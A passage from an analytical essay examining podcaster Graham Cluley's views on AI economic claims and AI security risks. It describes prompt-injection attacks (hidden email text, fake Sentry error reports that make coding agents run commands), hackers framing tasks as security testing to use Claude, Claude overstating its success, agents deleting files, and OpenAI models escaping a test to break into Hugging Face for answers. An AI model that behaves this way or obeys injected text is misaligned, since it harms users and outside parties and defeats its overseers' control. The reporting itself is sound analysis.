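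Later figures show the same pattern. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reported that AI was the most-used term on S&P 500 earnings calls in 2025. But of the companies that discussed AI on calls about the last quarter of that year, only 10% quantified its effect in specific uses, and only 1% quantified its effect on earnings. Those percentages come from Goldman Sachs via an anonymous web page, State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls*, so they deserve some caution.

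### "95% of AI pilots flop"

Cluley's third piece of evidence in that segment was the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. A pilot is a small trial before full adoption. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) gave the number in *The GenAI Divide*, a preliminary report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune (2025), whose article made the number famous, reported larger samples of 150 interviews and 350 employees.

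It is unclear what counted as success, though a pilot that broke even would have failed by any of the reported standards. RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) quotes Challapally and colleagues as writing that "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", while the rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune said the successful 5% achieved rapid growth in revenue. Elsewhere the researchers required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, but did not define either adjective.

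Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who reviewed the report the following February, found a worse problem in its arithmetic. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated AI tools made for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. The 95% counted as failures therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded.

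He also pointed out that the 5% seems to come from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three organisations. Such small numbers also undermine his replacement figure. If about ten organisations ran pilots and two or three succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in twenty to more than half. Some organisations that investigated these tools without trying them may have had good reasons, though the survey's leading explanation for stalled pilots was unwillingness to adopt new tools.

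A more encouraging result in the report got less attention. According to a second article in Fortune (2025), workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions. Wiblin's written summary gives the figure as over 90% of staff, which is a much larger claim, although he put it correctly in the podcast. The finding also fits poorly with an early item on *The AI Fix*, from June 2024, about AI products that people hyped but didn't much use, and more than a billion people now use AI.

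Cluley might have been expected to notice that, by Wiblin's account, all four researchers behind the report were working on AI agents or the systems that connect them. They concluded that companies needed that kind of technology and named their own project as one of the best ways forward. Their recommendation was much like the "magic amulet" that Ian Levy had accused security vendors of selling. The episode's links included the report, but Cluley's description repeated the 95% without qualification. Even a careful 5% figure would have described the AI of 2024 and early 2025, which is now well out of date.

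### The AI bubble

In *The AI Fix #78*, in November 2025, Stockley asked what Cluley called "the big question everyone is avoiding: are we in an AI bubble?" In a bubble, investors push prices far above what companies' future profits can justify. The show's links included one quoting Google's chief executive on "elements of irrationality" in the boom, and another headed "The Big Short Guy Just Bet $1 Billion That the AI Bubble Pops". The "Big Short Guy" is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash.

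The billion-dollar figure exaggerated Burry's bet, because it was the value of the shares his options covered. He said he had paid about $9.2 million for the larger of his two positions, which was against the software company Palantir. The other was against the chipmaker Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue has since doubled to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in November 2026. By July 2026, Burry had moved on to betting against Caterpillar, whose shares had risen 172% in an AI rally, according to Fortune.

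A year after Stockley's question, the AI companies' sales are plainly real. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge. Its commitments to future spending, mainly on computing, are more worrying. They total roughly $895 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, and make sense only if the company keeps growing quickly.

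Investors became nervous that autumn. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. But on 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly higher than when Stockley asked his question. People who called it a bubble then have not yet been proved right, though a much bigger fall is still possible.

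Share prices are weak evidence of whether AI is making ordinary businesses more productive, which was the point of Cluley's segment. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had so far raised US economic output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The *Financial Times* had similarly found in the filings a year earlier that suppliers of copper and electricity could explain how AI helped them, but most companies using AI could not. Furman was measuring the economy up to the autumn of 2026, when the strongest models had been on sale for only a few weeks.

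## 2025 to 2026: the AI risks Cluley treats as real and as overstated

Most of Cluley's worries about AI concern ordinary computer security. He thinks people are too quick to give AI agents their passwords, money and files, because a stranger may be able to give those agents instructions. He was slower to believe that AI had transformed crime, and he laughed at the idea that chatbots were plotting against humanity. Much of the evidence for what he thinks comes from full transcripts of *Smashing Security*.

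### Prompt injection and AI browsers

A large language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides text in a page or file, which an AI agent then treats as instructions from its user. This resembles the SQL injection used against TalkTalk. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable fix for language models.

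Cluley described a simple attack using hidden instructions in Smashing Security's *How hackers turned AI into their new henchman* (2025). A researcher wrote an email that included white text on a white background, in a font of size zero. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini for a summary, Gemini followed the hidden text and directed the recipient to a phishing site. The AI security firm Pangea hid its instructions in a copyright notice inside dangerous code, telling the AI to keep quiet about it and call the code safe. Most of the 12 models that Pangea tested were vulnerable, and Cluley concluded that people should be wary of an AI's verdict on whether code is safe. But he also said in the episode that he used AI to help with his own programming and found the results "very impressive".

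Cluley explained a more serious case in June 2026, in Smashing Security's *AI gets hacked, and BitLocker gets bypassed* (2026). Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Visitors' browsers must be able to send those reports, so the receiving address is public and anyone can post a false one. He compared the address to a letterbox. False reports were only a nuisance while people read them, but developers now ask AI coding agents to read the reports and fix the faults.

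A security company called Tenet wrote fake reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on how to fix the problem. An agent that followed the advice ran Tenet's command on the developer's computer, with access to everything the developer could reach. Tenet tried this on more than 100 real organisations, and it worked 85% of the time. Sentry said the attack was "technically not defensible" on its side and blocked only the specific text Tenet had used. Cluley thought Tenet should not have run code on strangers' machines without permission. He had a point, though doing so made the result more convincing than a laboratory demonstration. He said nobody should run an AI agent without "the tightest guardrails imaginable".

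In October 2025, in the notes to episode 74 of *The AI Fix*, Cluley wondered whether to trust an AI browser, which has an agent built in, with passwords, a credit card "or, frankly, anything at all". A malicious page normally has to fool the person reading it, but in an AI browser it may be enough to fool the agent, which might also be logged in to that person's bank. Even a model that resists most attacks can't be relied on to protect a credit card, because an attacker can keep trying different wording.

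A year later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected customers' personal AI agents operating inside their accounts. Bank of America emailed its customers to ask them not to share their login details with AI assistants. In *Smashing Security podcast #491*, Cluley (2026) summed up the bank's attitude to customers whose agents mishandle their money as "That's your problem, not theirs." This was a little too strong, because customers could be responsible for what an agent does with access they gave it voluntarily, but subject to consumer protections, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*. The bank would obviously prefer customers to bear such losses, but its advice is still sensible because a password typically lets an agent make payments as well as read a balance.

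One of that episode's sponsors, Dropzone AI, sells AI agents that investigate security alerts. Its representative, Edward Wu, was also interviewed about whether agents could help overstretched security teams. The view that agents are useful to security teams is compatible with the view that they shouldn't have people's banking passwords, but a sponsor stood to gain only from the first.

### Erased files and insecure robots

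An agent can do a lot of damage without any attacker. In December 2025, episode 80 of *The AI Fix* covered a user's report that Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, had erased an entire drive when the user wanted it to clear some temporary files. Krebs on Security (2026) described a similar accident two months later with OpenClaw, an assistant designed to take the initiative on its owner's behalf. It suddenly began deleting messages in bulk while Summer Yue, an AI expert who was director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was experimenting with it.

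Although two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, they show why an agent's permission to delete things matters more than how clever it is. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may destroy the only copy of something, so a backup it can't reach is better protection than an instruction to be careful.

In episode 71, in October 2025, the show covered a flaw in Unitree's robots that had little to do with artificial intelligence. The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found that several of the Chinese company's models used the same built-in encryption keys to set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. An attacker within radio range who knew the keys could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Shared keys are an old and avoidable mistake, of a kind Cluley had long criticised companies for.

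### Ransomware and espionage

In September 2025 Stockley tried to persuade Cluley that the previous month might prove one of the most consequential in the history of cybersecurity. He was talking about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organisation's computers, usually after stealing its data, and demand payment. He argued that gangs were short of skilled people, because someone has to explore each victim's network by hand, which can take months. Even the worst month on record, February 2025, had only 1,013 known attacks. If AI agents could do the exploring, gangs could attack many more organisations.

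Stockley's evidence was an Anthropic report about a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to find vulnerable systems, steal passwords, sort through stolen data and write the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Stockley thought this was in line with normal ransoms, although he had just said the average payment was $1.13 million.

Cluley agreed at the start that people had made many predictions about AI and crime, but that "real hard evidence of a significant shift" was not so obvious. By the end he accepted that an agent could be horribly effective at picking through stolen data. Stockley's reasoning about staff shortages was good, but one criminal was little evidence for it. Stockley had also predicted such attacks that January in a report for his employer, ThreatDown, which sells protection against them.

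*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, made a much worse argument for the same conclusion. It stated that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. The researchers had examined about 2,800 incidents and counted those they attributed to groups that used AI. Even if they were right about the groups, this couldn't show that AI had played any part in a particular attack. A group that had used AI only once, for example to translate a ransom note, could have had all its attacks counted.

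Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, objected that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major group used AI, including Emotet, which he said had not existed for years. MIT took the paper down. Some of its authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI products for managing cyber-risk. *The AI Fix* covered the withdrawal in episode 77, about a month after Cluley had repeated, without qualification, MIT's 95% figure for failed AI pilots.

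The following week the show again covered Anthropic, which had announced in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers had divided the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was testing defences for a security company. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

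The notes Cluley published for episode 78 include a joke that Anthropic had caught "the first autonomous AI cyber-spy" but had failed "to provide much in the way of evidence". It is unclear from the notes which presenter made this objection, but it was fair. Anthropic named no victims and released none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let other defenders look for the same people. In September, Stockley had called such reports "our very best source of intelligence" on criminals' use of AI, because only a few companies run the models. This also means that outsiders can seldom check the reports.

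Later evidence has made Anthropic's story much easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm the details. Microsoft said in October 2026 that a China-aligned group, Storm-0940, had used an AI-powered tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on organisations around the world, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The following month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

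Stockley had been right about scale, though somewhat early. But the centre found that the attacks were only faster, cheaper and more persistent, not new, and it said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Experts quoted by KRDO in August 2026 had similarly said that people still directed real attacks and that AI mostly helped them with old methods such as phishing.

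### Moltbook and AI "going rogue"

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days it claimed to have 1.5 million agents, and some had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism or demanded a purge of humanity. Elon Musk reportedly called it an early stage of the singularity, the hypothetical point when AI begins to advance beyond human control.

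In *Smashing Security podcast #454*, Cluley said the culprits seemed to be mostly "humans pretending to be bots". *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers asked ChatGPT how to pose as an agent and was posting within minutes. Rogers wrote about a bot's fear of death and received thoughtful replies, apparently from other people. The security firm Wiz found at most tens of thousands of people behind the 1.5 million agents. The site did so little checking that one researcher could register about half a million fake agents with a simple script.

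These findings show only that nobody could tell who was posting, and Cluley claimed more than that. One person can run many agents that write their own posts, and Rogers was only guessing about the replies. Still, genuine posts by agents would have been poor evidence of a plot, because language models are trained on plenty of science fiction about rebellious machines and readily continue in that style if a discussion prompts it.

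Cluley's concerns about Moltbook's security were better founded. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had boasted that AI wrote all the code, and he had left much of the database open. Researchers found 35,000 email addresses and private messages containing keys to people's OpenAI accounts. An attacker could have edited existing posts to plant instructions for thousands of agents to read. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that security researchers saw the site as a "lethal trifecta". The phrase usually refers to an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out.

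That July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment. According to Scientific American, the company was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service connected to the environment and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into it to get them.

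In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, Cluley (2026) disliked the headlines about rogue AI. He blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly and wrote that the models had done what "powerful, unrestrained AI systems might be expected to do". An expert interviewed by Scientific American also rejected the word "rogue" and called the behaviour cheating.

Cluley was right about who was responsible, but the models may still have been out of control. The missing safeguards explain why the models were willing to hack, but not why they attacked a company outside the test, which nobody had asked them to do. If powerful systems can be expected to behave this way, as Cluley suggested, then people who worry about losing control of AI have a stronger case than his criticism of the headlines implies.

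He seems to have known this. In the article, written as questions and answers, the imaginary questioner concludes that there is no need to worry about AI going rogue, and Cluley replies, "Errm.. I haven't said that, have I?" He adds that even the best-known AI companies cannot necessarily be trusted to contain their models, and he tells businesses to plan for attacks that AI carries out without human involvement. Ten months earlier, he had seen little hard evidence that AI had changed crime.

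This is the closest Cluley has come to a considered view on losing control of AI. It does not extend to existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. That subject came up on *The AI Fix* in jokes and other people's research, which don't establish what he believes about it.

### Gartner's forecasts

Cluley wrote the Hugging Face article for Bitdefender, a security vendor. He credits Hugging Face's "AI-powered security solutions" with detecting the attack but doesn't say what the AI did. His work for another vendor, Fortra, includes a forecast that he might have mocked if a chief executive had made it.

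On 26 November 2025, Fortra published an article that Cluley lists on his site as "Shadow AI security breaches will hit 40% of all companies by 2030, warns Gartner". Gartner is a technology research and advisory firm, and "shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. The article's first sentence softened "will" to "could". But Gartner had predicted "security and compliance incidents", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner*, a much wider category than breaches. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a chatbot may cause a compliance incident even if no outsider sees them. Such incidents may well affect more than 40% of companies by 2030, but the headline suggests something considerably worse.

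Petri's *Shadow AI Is Becoming a Major Enterprise Threat* reports that 69% of the 302 cybersecurity leaders Gartner surveyed between March and May 2025 knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools at work. Getting from what managers suspect today to a percentage for 2030 requires further assumptions, which Fortra's article didn't address. It added figures from UpGuard, a security firm, and from Microsoft, which sells AI tools that employers can approve as alternatives. The article reasonably advised employers to provide approved tools and train staff rather than simply ban AI, because people will hide their use of it. Below the article, Fortra promoted its own AI guide and described embracing AI as "an operational necessity" for security companies.

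Sixteen days later, Fortra published another article that Cluley lists, "Gartner tells businesses to block AI browsers now". TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the Gartner analysts as writing that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which also sells security services, objected that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies".

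Malik's objection was close to the shadow AI article's warning about bans. But Gartner's advice on browsers is easier to defend than a ban on all AI, because a browser's agent can act inside accounts where an employee is already logged in. Gartner's advice also agrees with what Cluley had said on his own podcast, so there is no reason to think he adopted the view to please Fortra. The 40% forecast is a better example of Cluley being less sceptical when writing for a vendor's website.

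### Three tests for an AI scare

Cluley has not set out a method for judging these claims, but his examples suggest that he asks whether the threat has already happened, whether other people can check it, and who profits from the claim. The Sentry attack did well on the first two because Tenet had made it work against real organisations and explained how. The MIT paper did badly on all three.

A profit motive is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it doesn't prove the claim false. Tenet, Pangea and Wiz all stood to gain from frightening people about AI security, yet the weaknesses they described were real. It is usually more informative to ask whether others can check the claim, but this was little help with Anthropic's espionage report because the company held nearly all the evidence.

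Asking whether something has already happened works well for phishing and ransomware, because defenders can learn from the first few victims. It works much less well for an irreversible disaster, and it can lead to the mistake Peter Norton made about viruses. Experiments can provide some of the evidence earlier. OpenAI's test showed that its models would attack an outside company to get answers. OpenAI could have learned this without harming anyone if it had disconnected the test from the internet, as Cluley recommended.
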